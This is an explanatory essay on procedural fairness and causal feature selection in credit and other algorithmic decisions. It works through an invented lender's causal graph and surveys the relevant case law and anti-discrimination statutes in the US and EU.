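# Procedural fairness and causal feature selection in algorithmic decisions

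## What does it mean to allow or forbid an input?

Procedural fairness is the fairness of how an institution reaches a decision, as opposed to the fairness of the result. Lenders, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Whether the process is fair depends partly on the choice of inputs (also called features), the recorded facts about a person that the model may use. Causal feature selection methods choose inputs using a model of cause and effect, keeping or dropping each one according to how it connects a trait such as race to the decision.

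A lender's choice of inputs can cost it money. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, which agreed to stop using an input named Cohort Default Rate. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), writing for the law firm Paul Hastings, describe the input as the average rate of loan defaults associated with particular colleges and put the settlement at $2.5 million. The office alleged in the settlement document that using the input had led to disparate outcomes for the state's consumers. A college's default rate is not an applicant's race, and it may well help predict who repays. On what grounds should a lender give it up?

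### An invented lender

Real credit models have too many inputs to think about at once, so consider a lender that makes loans of one fixed size and records seven facts about each borrower.

| Variable | What is true of it in the example |
|---|---|
| Race | The protected attribute. There are two groups of equal size, A and B |
| Loan duration | Short or long. The lender treats it as admissible |
| Monthly instalment | Depends only on the duration |
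| Postcode | Riverside or hillside. Depends on race and helps to predict default |
| Browser type | Unrelated to race. One browser garbles the payment page, so its users miss payments by accident |
| Surname initial | Related to race, but no help in predicting default once the lender knows the other facts |
| Default | The target: what the lender wants to predict |

In *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) call a variable "admissible" if a protected attribute is allowed to influence the outcome through it. Loan duration is one of their examples, because they reason that it reflects the applicant's preference. The lender has not yet decided whether the postcode, the instalment, the browser or the initial is admissible.

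To build its model, the lender gives a learning algorithm its records of past loans. Each record lists a borrower's inputs and a label, repaid or defaulted. The algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the inputs with few mistakes, and that rule is the model. The lender then applies the model to a new applicant's inputs to predict the unknown label. Any pattern that improves predictions on the old records is liable to end up in the rule, regardless of why the pattern exists.

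Forbidding an input can therefore mean more than one thing. The lender might use race during training but keep it out of the finished model, which researchers call a disparate learning process. It might keep race out of both training and the finished model. Or it might also try to exclude information about race that other inputs carry.

An input that carries such information is a proxy, and the word covers two different complaints. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) points out that saying postcode *is* a proxy for race reports an association, whereas saying a model *uses* postcode as a proxy describes how the model works. The association means that someone who knows the postcode can guess the race better than chance. The surname initial is also a proxy for race by association, yet a well-trained model that already has the postcode and the duration gives it no weight. Without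 the postcode, the initial becomes useful, because it is a clue to race and race is a clue to the postcode.

But associations are easy to find. Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag a great many inputs as able, to some degree, to stand in for a protected attribute. In the invented town, loan duration is one of them. Suppose three quarters of group B and one quarter of group A take the long loan, and the same shares live by the river. Duration and postcode are then equally good clues to race, but the lender has approved only one of them.

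### Fair process, fair outcome

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), brought the distinction between process and outcome fairness into machine learning from research on justice in organisations. Process fairness concerns how a decision is made, and outcome fairness concerns how its results are distributed across people and groups. They list four reasons an input may seem unfair to use: the person did not choose it, it is hard to assess reliably, using it invades privacy, or it has no causal bearing on what the decision is about. A data table settles few of these questions, because the answers depend on background knowledge about the input and the society around it.

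A decision process can be fair even when its outcomes are not, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the lender approves every application for a short loan and refuses every application for a long one, because long loans default more often. The lender doesn't use race or postcode, and it judges every applicant by the same criterion, the loan length they chose. If length is a fair input, the process is fair. The lender still approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B.

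Now suppose a manager wants equal approval rates. The lender refuses a third of group A's short-loan applicants, chosen at random, and approves a third of group B's long-loan applicants. Each group's approval rate is now 50%. But the lender may, because of race, refuse a member of group A who asked for the safer loan while lending to a member of group B who asked for the riskier one. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that equal rates across groups can often require treating otherwise similar people differently, which conflicts with other ideas of equality and is in some cases illegal. Readers who defend the manager's scheme as a remedy for past wrongs need an argument for the process as well as one for the outcome.

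The lopsided outcome of the duration rule has real counterparts. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The simplest model excluded the sensitive attributes, but its disparate-impact ratio (one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other's) was still 0.67 for a marginalised subgroup. In the invented case, the ratio is 0.33. We cannot tell from either ratio whether the process was unfair. On the view that the philosopher John Rawls called pure procedural justice, a just result is whatever a just process produces, so a ratio of 0.33 would be no objection if the process were just.

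Outcome figures can also look fine when the process is bad. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that two models with identical distributions of predictions may judge different groups by entirely different criteria, and an audit of outcomes alone would miss this difference.

The list of inputs captures only part of a decision process. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) objects that approving inputs one by one ignores what the model then does with them. That seems right, because a model could penalise long loans for group B but not for group A if it could infer group membership from postcodes. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports a broader complaint from Xiang and Raji, that machine learning researchers use "procedural fairness" more narrowly than lawyers do and should examine the whole system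 around an algorithm and how people use it. Researchers have turned to causal graphs for the narrower question of which inputs to allow.

### The lender's causal graph

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow runs from X to Y if all the other variables in the graph can be fixed at values where changing X from outside still makes a difference to Y.

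In the lender's graph, race has arrows to duration, postcode and surname initial. (Whether race can be a cause at all is disputed.) Duration has an arrow to instalment and another directly to default, since a longer loan leaves more months in which the borrower could lose their job. Instalment has an arrow to default because a smaller monthly sum is easier to pay. Postcode also has an arrow to default because, for example, flooding near a river could leave borrowers with repair bills and less money for repayments. The last arrow runs from browser to default.

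The missing arrows are also claims. The graph has no direct arrow from race to default, so in this town race affects repayment only through where people live and which loans they take. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If we added flooding, the arrow from postcode to default would become two arrows, one from postcode to flooding and one from flooding to default.

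A variable in the middle of such a chain is a mediator. Postcode mediates the effect of race on default, and so does duration. Race is also a common cause of postcode and surname initial, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. Default is a collider on any path where two arrows point into it, such as browser → default ← postcode.

Two unrelated causes of a collider can become related when we look only at cases where the collider has a particular value. For example, browser and postcode are unrelated among all applicants but related among those who defaulted, because a defaulter whose browser worked properly probably had some other trouble, and so is more likely to live by the river. This can happen even when nobody means to look at a subset. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that lenders learn who repays only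 among people to whom they gave a loan. If earlier staff approved applicants partly on postcode and partly on browser, approval is a collider, and browser type may be related to race in the lender's records even though the two are unrelated among all applicants.

A path is any sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path if that variable is a mediator or common cause on the path. A collider blocks its path unless the collider or something it affects is held fixed. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are conditionally independent, meaning that once the values of the fixed variables are known, learning one of the two doesn't help predict the other.

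Take the surname initial and default. Every path between them runs back to race and then out through postcode or duration. Hold both of those fixed and all the paths are blocked, so

P(default | initial, postcode, duration) = P(default | postcode, duration).

Holding only duration fixed would not separate the initial from default, because the path initial ← race → postcode → default would stay open. It is enough to separate the instalment from race. The browser is separated from race without holding anything fixed, because every path between them passes through the collider at default.

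### Observing a value and setting it

So far the lender has only observed variables. An intervention sets a variable X to a value x from outside, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x). On the graph, it removes every arrow into X and leaves the other arrows in place. Observing that X has the value x removes no arrows, so the observed value still gives evidence about its causes.

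For example, suppose every borrower has a 5% chance of default, plus 5 percentage points for living by the river and 15 for a long loan. These figures are averages over browsers and instalments. Within each racial group, assume postcode and duration are unrelated. Group A then defaults at a rate of 10% and group B at 20%. Suppose also that 80% of group A have surnames starting with A to M, compared with 20% of group B.

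| Value | Default rate when the lender observes it | Default rate when someone sets it for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Initial A–M | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Initial N–Z | 18.0% | 15.0% |
| Hillside postcode | 10.6% | 12.5% |
| Riverside postcode | 19.4% | 17.5% |

The top row follows from simple counts. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 have an initial from A to M: 400 from group A, of whom 40 default, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 default. That is 60 in 500, or 12%. If a decree gave everyone a surname starting with B, the initial would no longer be a clue to race. Nobody's finances would change, so the default rate would be that of the whole population, 150 in 1,000, or 15%.

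Only part of the link between postcode and default is causal. People who live by the river default 8.8 points more often, but moving people there at random would produce a gap of only 5 points. The rest of the gap exists because riverside residents more often belong to group B, whose members more often take long loans.

The lender can intervene on the model's input by changing the postcode on an application, leaving every other entry alone and running the model again. If the prediction changes, the model uses the postcode. Comparing predictions for actual riverside and hillside applicants is a poorer test, as Tschantz's account of the do notation makes clear, because the applicants' other inputs differ too. The intervention tests only the model, not whether moving house within the town would change anyone's chance of default.

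### What the arrows leave open

In the lender's graph, the routes race → duration → default and race → postcode → default have the same shape. In the numbers above, duration and postcode are equally informative about race, and duration has the larger effect on default. Nothing in the graph marks one route as permitted and the other as suspect. Galhotra and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which requires someone to supply a list of admissible variables at the start, and that list depends on the application.

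The lender allowed loan duration as an input because applicants choose it. But the arrow from race to duration would look the same if group B had less in savings and could not afford the larger instalments, or if the lender's own staff steered group B towards long loans. Loftus and colleagues find the same difficulty in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the university admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women, although each department admitted the two sexes at about the same rate. More of the women had applied to the most selective departments. Department choice is a mediator between sex and admission. One can treat it as the applicant's own responsibility, or one can judge the outcome unfair because of the upbringing and schooling that shaped the choice, even if no admissions committee did anything wrong.

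A more detailed graph would help with some of this. If the lender added a variable for advice from staff, the graph would show steering and preference as separate pathways from race, and few people would defend the steering. Savings are harder, since reasonable people disagree about whether a lender must answer for differences in wealth that it did not create. Mitchell and colleagues see causal language as useful because it makes these value judgments explicit by having people mark pathways as acceptable or unacceptable. The decision to look only at effects of race is also a value judgment. If the same history shaped both an applicant's race and the family's wealth at birth, part of the link between race and lending is not an effect of race. Causal definitions of fairness permit that part, whereas researchers who measure health disparities count it as part of the disparity.

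A correct causal graph shows the paths through which race influences a loan decision. Can it also show which of those paths are permitted, or must someone decide that before drawing the graph?

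## What does the law mean by a fair process, and does it reach a model's inputs?

Somebody has to decide which causal routes from race to a loan decision are acceptable, and judges have thought about fair decisions for much longer than computer scientists have. English law's basic standard, natural justice, has two parts. The rule against bias bars people from judging cases in which they have a stake or a prejudice, and the right to a fair hearing gives people notice of the case against them and a real chance to answer it. Courts have applied the rule against bias strictly. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside the Lord Chancellor's ruling in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it, without requiring proof that the shares had influenced him.

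Judges later extended these rules from courts to officials. In 1958 the Brighton police authority dismissed its chief constable, Charles Ridge, after criminal proceedings against him, without letting him defend himself. The House of Lords held in *Ridge v Baldwin* (1963) that the authority had breached natural justice, although it was an administrative body. In *Nicholson* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada considered an Ontario police board that had dismissed an officer 15 months into an 18-month probation without giving a reason. The court held by five votes to four that administrative bodies owe a general duty of fairness, so the board should have told Nicholson why and let him respond. Both courts could rule on the procedure without deciding whether the man deserved to lose his job.

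The American counterpart is due process. The US Constitution forbids government to take away a person's life, liberty or property without it, and how much process is due depends on the case. In the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a state agency had concluded from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons, he disputed them by letter, and his benefits stopped. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

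- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure would lead to a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, doctors' reports were fairly reliable evidence, and he could see the agency's evidence before his benefits ended and get a full hearing afterwards.

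Inputs matter to this balance mainly because they can be wrong. Suppose a public agency used the invented lender's model and wrongly recorded a hillside applicant as living by the river. Due process would probably require some way to correct the entry. But if an applicant does live by the river and objects to the agency using postcodes at all, a hearing on the facts of her case would not help her, because her entry is correct. If the lender were a private company, the constitutional guarantee would not apply to it.

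### Relevant to what?

Administrative law does have one rule about inputs, which requires officials who exercise discretion to weigh relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones. In the English case *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), Lord Greene gave the example of an authority that dismisses a teacher because she has red hair. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court similarly said that an agency's decision is normally unlawful if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

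"Relevant" could mean that a fact predicts the outcome, that it affects the outcome, or that the legislature authorised officials to consider it. A fact can be relevant in one sense but not another. Suppose a statute creates a public loan agency and instructs it to refuse applicants who cannot afford the repayments. Four of the invented lender's inputs would then be classified as follows.

| Input | Do default rates differ with it? | Does it affect default? | Does it bear on affordability? |
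|---|---|---|---|
| Loan duration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Postcode | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the cost of flood repairs |
| Browser type | Yes | Yes | No |
| Surname initial | Yes | No | No |

The browser that garbles the payment page is the hard case because it both predicts default and causes it. But an official who refused loans to its users would be turning away people who can afford to repay, which the statute does not authorize.

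Courts generally take the third reading and work out what is relevant from the statute's wording and purpose. On that reading, red hair would presumably still be a bad reason to dismiss a teacher even if red-haired teachers in some district took more sick leave. A causal graph could help an official show that an input bears on the statute's purpose, but it could not determine what the purpose is, and a vaguely worded statute leaves much of the choice of purpose to the official.

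German law on credit scoring combines the predictive reading with a limit of another kind. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), quoted a German statute under which the data behind a score must be "demonstrably relevant" to the probability in question, according to a recognised statistical method. The statute also forbids scores that rest on address data alone, and it requires companies to tell people beforehand if they will use an address. The invented lender could therefore use postcode together with duration, but not postcode by itself. No statistical method would produce that restriction, because addresses can predict repayment perfectly well. (The German court that referred the case doubted whether this provision was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left it to check.)

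The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. The company specifies that purpose, which must be explicit and legitimate. A lender that names "predicting default" as its purpose has largely established that every good predictor is relevant.

### Courts and scoring software

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He scored high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge cited the scores among the reasons for ruling out probation and imposed a sentence that included six years in prison. The developer, Northpointe, treated the program's weights as a trade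 secret.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent. The court reasoned that although Loomis could not examine how COMPAS combined its information, he could check the 21 listed questions and answers about his record and argue that the scores were wrong. It also restricted future use of the scores. Judges may consult them, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. Reports must carry warnings, including one that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

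These restrictions are hard to reconcile with the trial judge's decision, since he cited the scores while ruling out probation. The justices relied on his later statement that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the scores, which makes *Loomis* a weak precedent for anyone whose score did change the result.

Loomis also objected to gender as an input. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated gender as a factor that contributes to crime or merely compared each offender with others of the same gender. The justices never settled this causal question, because they held that using gender "promotes accuracy", to the benefit of defendants as well as the justice system. They added that Loomis had not shown that the trial judge relied on gender. Wisconsin law forbids sentencing judges to rely on "clearly irrelevant or improper factors", which allows for a factor to be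 relevant and still improper. A gain in accuracy shows only that a factor is relevant. If that were enough to justify using a factor, it would justify using race wherever race improved a forecast. The justices did not have to address that problem, and they noted that Loomis had brought no claim under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

Teachers in Houston had more success by challenging the calculation. Their school district rated them with EVAAS, a program that compares the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The district could not see the program's source code and did not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district would not promptly correct mistakes it found, because a new analysis would cost money and might change every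 other teacher's report.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. He concluded that the teachers were in a similar position because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district could keep the vendor's trade secrets, but it could not base dismissals on them. The ruling was not a final judgment, and the district later settled. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement effectively ended the district's use of such scores to dismiss teachers.

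Smith's definition of accuracy matters to anyone who wants to challenge an input. For this claim, a score was accurate if the vendor's own formula, run properly on the right data, produced it. Whether the formula measured good teaching was a separate question, and the teachers lost on it. They argued that the scores were biased against teachers of certain types and sizes of class. But the district needed only a rational connection between the scores and effective teaching, and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that the two were correlated. Few real inputs would fail this test. Smith's example of an irrational measure, quoted from a Tennessee court, was judging teachers by whether the Nashville Sounds baseball team had a winning season.

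EU law applies to private lenders as well as governments. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, a lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but would not disclose its components or their weights, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, with exceptions, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

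Where an exception applies, the person normally keeps the right to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. With narrow exceptions, Article 22 also bars automated decisions from using special categories of data as inputs. These include data that reveal ethnic origin or concern health. The restriction is based on a list of sensitive subjects, so it applies even if the data are highly predictive.

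In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Information she later obtained from the assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement because it would not be intelligible to her. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The invented lender could produce such an explanation by intervening on its model's inputs. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

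The judges tied this right to CK's ability to contest the decision. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed her date of birth, address and sex among the data that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. She could learn from an explanation that her address had lowered her score. The judges did not rule on whether a credit agency may use addresses to score people.

### Inputs and the rights of the person judged

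An institution owes the person it judges notice, reasons, a hearing and the correction of errors. Most technical work on process fairness leaves these duties out and studies what goes into the model or how the model uses it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, for instance, describes procedural fairness as requiring that the criteria for judging people not vary systematically across protected groups. A bank could meet that requirement without giving applicants notice or reasons.

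The same survey traces the idea to *Procedural Justice* (1975), by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, though the book studied something different. Thibaut and Walker staged disputes in the laboratory and varied who controlled the evidence. Whether they won or lost, participants tended to rate a procedure as fairer when the two sides presented their own evidence than when an investigator took charge of it. Psychologists now call the opportunity to present one's case "voice".

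In 1980 another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, proposed six rules that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. A good choice of inputs partly satisfies three of them.

| Leventhal's rule | What it requires | What a choice of inputs can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same standards for different people and at different times | The same facts count for everyone, though the model may weigh them differently |
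| Bias suppression | Decision-makers set aside self-interest and preconceptions | Little, since whoever chooses the inputs may have a stake |
| Accuracy | Decisions rest on good information | It can exclude unreliable kinds of data, but cannot catch a wrong entry |
| Correctability | Someone can reverse a bad decision | Nothing |
| Representativeness | The process reflects the concerns of those it affects | Little, unless those people help to choose |
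| Ethicality | The process respects basic moral standards | It can exclude facts that are too private to use |

There is still a good case for concentrating on inputs. Hearings and appeals help only those who pursue them, and CK's experience suggests how much persistence that can take. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in a dispute over a €10 phone contract in October 2019, and in February 2025 she was still trying to enforce the ruling. A rule against an unfair input protects all applicants, including those who never learn why the lender refused them. Researchers can also test for compliance before a lender uses the model.

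Another weakness of voice as a standard is that it can make a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot affect the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students who could comment on a work target only after it had been set still rated the procedure as fairer than students with no say did. An institution could exploit this by inviting comments it doesn't intend to use.

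The argument against the reduction is that no list made in advance can cover everyone's circumstances. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reported that the state's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances that the assessment does not capture. In the invented town, a riverside applicant might live in a house on stilts. None of the lender's seven recorded facts would show this, and she could raise it only if someone had to listen. The same is true of a clerk's typing error in an input that everybody agrees is fair.

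Studying inputs separately seems a reasonable division of labour, as long as someone else provides the hearing. Treating the list of inputs as the whole of process fairness is much worse, because an agency could then call its process fair while refusing to show people their scores. But the legal rights don't make the list unnecessary. Suppose a hearing officer confirms that an applicant lives by the river, in an ordinary house, and that riverside borrowers default more often. Due process gives the officer no reason to disregard her postcode. The applicant would need a law that forbids either the input or the harm that comes from using it.

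## Which inputs does discrimination law forbid, and on what grounds?

American law gives the riverside applicant two main ways to object to the use of her postcode. She could allege disparate treatment, meaning that the lender treated her differently because of her race, or disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice burdens her racial group without adequate justification. Courts developed both theories largely in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and later applied them to housing and credit.

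### Treating people differently because of race

Title VII forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, sex and certain other attributes. In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang (2021) observes that American law generally frames discrimination in these terms. This raises a causal question about the effect of race on the decision, not on repayment. If the lender's model had race as an input, an auditor could test for this effect by changing that entry.

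Economists call it statistical discrimination when a lender uses race as a clue to a fact it can't observe, such as wealth. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) explains that fair lending law probably prohibits this, and that a lender could not defend it by proving that race improved its predictions.

The invented lender does not use race, so the applicant's claim would probably fail unless she could show that it picked postcodes in order to keep out group B. Some American lenders did that when they refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. The manager's scheme for equal approval rates is more legally risky, because it deliberately treats applicants differently by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial disparity in the results.

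### Burdening a group without justification

Disparate impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. Employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs well. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful whether or not the company meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991, and a case now proceeds in three steps:

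1. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally valid practice that discriminates less.

The causal question in the first step is whether the practice caused the disparity. Xiang notes that the Supreme Court required a "causal connection" between the two in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case. In the invented town, one would test for this by comparing the gap in the lender's approval rates with and without the postcode in the model. If the gap stayed the same because loan duration was producing it, the applicant would have challenged the wrong input. The third step also requires a comparison, between the employer's practice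 and an alternative it didn't use.

Courts have not consistently asked whether an input causes the outcome of interest, though business necessity is the natural place to ask. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama defended its requirement that prison guards be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds by arguing that size was related to strength. The Supreme Court accepted that strength might be necessary but found no evidence linking these minimums to the amount of strength the job needed, and it pointed out that the state could test strength directly.

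Discrimination law has been applied more leniently to credit. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) reported in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that no disparate impact challenge to credit scores had yet succeeded, partly because regulators interpret business necessity broadly. A credit score, which summarises someone's borrowing record, predicts default but does not cause the borrower to miss a payment.

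### Causes that the law forbids

Some statutes ban an input even when it plausibly affects the outcome. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination based on age, marital status and receipt of public assistance, as well as race and sex. Gillis points out that age and reliance on public assistance could affect a borrower's future income, and that marital status could affect whether someone keeps paying a mortgage that exceeds the home's value.

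ECOA's exceptions are not based on causation either. A lender may ask about age or public assistance to judge how much income an applicant has and how long it will probably last. It may ask about marital status to work out what property it could claim after a default. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as an input as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over, although any effect of age on repayment presumably doesn't stop at 62.

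The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars American health insurers and employers from using genetic information. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives the example of Huntington's disease. Essentially everyone whose HTT gene has more than a certain number of repeats develops the disease, and no other known factor helps to predict who will. This mutation is among the best-established causes of any disease, yet a health insurer may not charge more because of it. GINA does not cover life insurance, where state rules vary, even though the gene has the same effect on the body whichever policy a person buys.

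In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union stopped insurers from basing premiums on sex. A 2004 EU directive required equal premiums but let member states permit differences if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court struck down this exception from December 21, 2012, because an exception without a time limit defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment. Advocate General Juliane Kokott had made a more causal argument, that insurers were using sex as a stand-in for habits and working conditions that were the real sources of risk. The Court did not adopt her argument, and its own reasoning would apply even if hormones explained the whole difference in life expectancy.

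Guidance from the European Commission then addressed inputs related to sex. Car insurers could keep charging more for powerful engines, even though men tend to drive them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. They could not base prices on the driver's height or weight. Causal reasoning helps distinguish these inputs, but only after the law has banned the use of sex and so determined what insurers must not measure indirectly.

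Prince and Schwarcz describe several aims of laws that forbid useful predictors, none of which depends on the predictors being spurious. One is to share risk, since people with costly illnesses might otherwise be unable to buy insurance. Another is to avoid discouraging valuable behaviour, such as taking a genetic test or joining medical research. Legislators may also want to limit the effects of past discrimination or stop institutions from judging individuals by stereotypes.

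The rule "causal inputs are fair inputs" is therefore a poor summary of the law, because legislatures forbid some causes and courts tolerate some predictors that are not causes. Defending the rule as a moral principle, and calling the statutes mistaken, would mean arguing that people with the Huntington's gene should pay the full expected cost of having it. Evidence of causation can still help a lender show business necessity or rebut the charge that it is using a proxy for race.

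### When an input stands in for a protected attribute

Banning an attribute raises the problem of proxies. Under Prince and Schwarcz's narrow definition, a neutral-looking practice is proxy discrimination only if its disparate impact is part of what makes it useful to the decision-maker. The disparate impact may be useful because the decision-maker wants to harm the group, as in redlining. Proxy discrimination may also be unintentional, because group membership helps predict something the decision-maker legitimately wants to know.

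They illustrate this with a life insurer whose algorithm raises prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are linked to cancer. Membership helps the insurer predict claims because it is evidence about a person's genes, so the algorithm uses it as a proxy for genetic information. The higher prices fall mostly on Black customers, but membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

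Prince and Schwarcz divide the unintentional cases by why the protected attribute is predictive.

| Their term | Why the attribute predicts the outcome | Their example | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | It causes the outcome | Visits to a Huntington's support website reveal the gene | No, more data reveals the gene better |
| Opaque | It stands for something nobody can yet measure | Sex predicts car accidents because it is related to careful driving | Only if someone finds a way to measure care |
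| Indirect | It stands for something measurable that the model lacks | Viewing habits reveal sex, which hints at height for a job that needs tall people | Often, if the employer records height |

They doubt that disparate impact law can stop this. A good proxy improves the prediction, so a firm can readily claim business necessity, and a plaintiff will struggle to find an alternative that predicts equally well. Banning obvious proxies only leads the algorithm to use others. One remedy they consider is to allow only approved inputs. The Affordable Care Act does this for the health insurers it covers, which may set premiums only by the number of people insured, area, age and smoking.

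They also propose requiring a plausible causal story for the inputs that matter most, arguing that an input causally linked to the outcome "cannot be acting as a proxy". The invented town is a counterexample, because a causal story can justify using an input without justifying the weight the model gives it. Living by the river does raise the risk of default, but a model that had postcode and not duration would also raise riverside residents' predicted risk by the part of the gap that comes from postcode's link with race.

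### The Input Accountability Test

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues are more hopeful about existing law. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, a 2020 working paper, they argue that courts have never accepted predictive accuracy as enough. Their authorities include *Dothard* and *Lanning* (1999), in which a federal appeals court considered a transit police force that required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. The court rejected the theory that more fitness is always better and asked for the minimum needed to do the job. (The transit authority won in 2002, after the case went back for reconsideration under that standard.)

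From these cases they derive the Input Accountability Test, which asks whether an input penalises members of a protected group who are in fact qualified. The tester first chooses a target that the law accepts, such as strength for a prison guard or creditworthiness for a borrower. She then takes past records in which the target is known and uses regression, a standard method for fitting one variable to another, to predict the input from the target. For height and strength, the equation is

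height = α × strength + ε.

The number α converts strength into expected height, and the residual ε is the part of a person's height that their strength does not explain. Finally, she checks whether ε is correlated with sex. If it is, the employer should drop height from the model.

Bartlett and colleagues tried this test on 800 simulated prison guards. The simulated women were weaker than the men on average, and shorter than men of equal strength. A height cut-off of 5 feet 10 inches failed the test. A measure of muscle mass, simulated as strength plus random noise, passed. Muscle mass would still screen out more women than men, but the test permits a disparity that comes entirely from the target, strength.

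This example uses repayment as the target for 1,000 of the invented lender's borrowers. In group A, 450 repaid, and 108 of those lived by the river. In group B, 400 repaid, and 295 of those lived by the river. Postcode fails because a lender that refused riverside applicants would turn away 24% of the good borrowers in group A and 74% of those in group B. The table shows this result alongside Prince and Schwarcz's suggested check of whether an input remains about as predictive once race is held fixed.

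| Input (riskier value) | Extra default risk among all borrowers | Extra risk within each racial group | Share of good borrowers with this value: group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode (riverside) | 8.8 points | 5 points | 24% | 74% |
| Duration (long) | 16.3 points | 15 points | 22% | 71% |
| Surname initial (N–Z) | 6 points | 0 points | 20% | 80% |

Under the Prince and Schwarcz check, the initial is purely a proxy for race, postcode is partly one, and loan duration is hardly one. The Input Accountability Test rejects all three, including loan duration, which the lender had approved and which has the largest effect on default.

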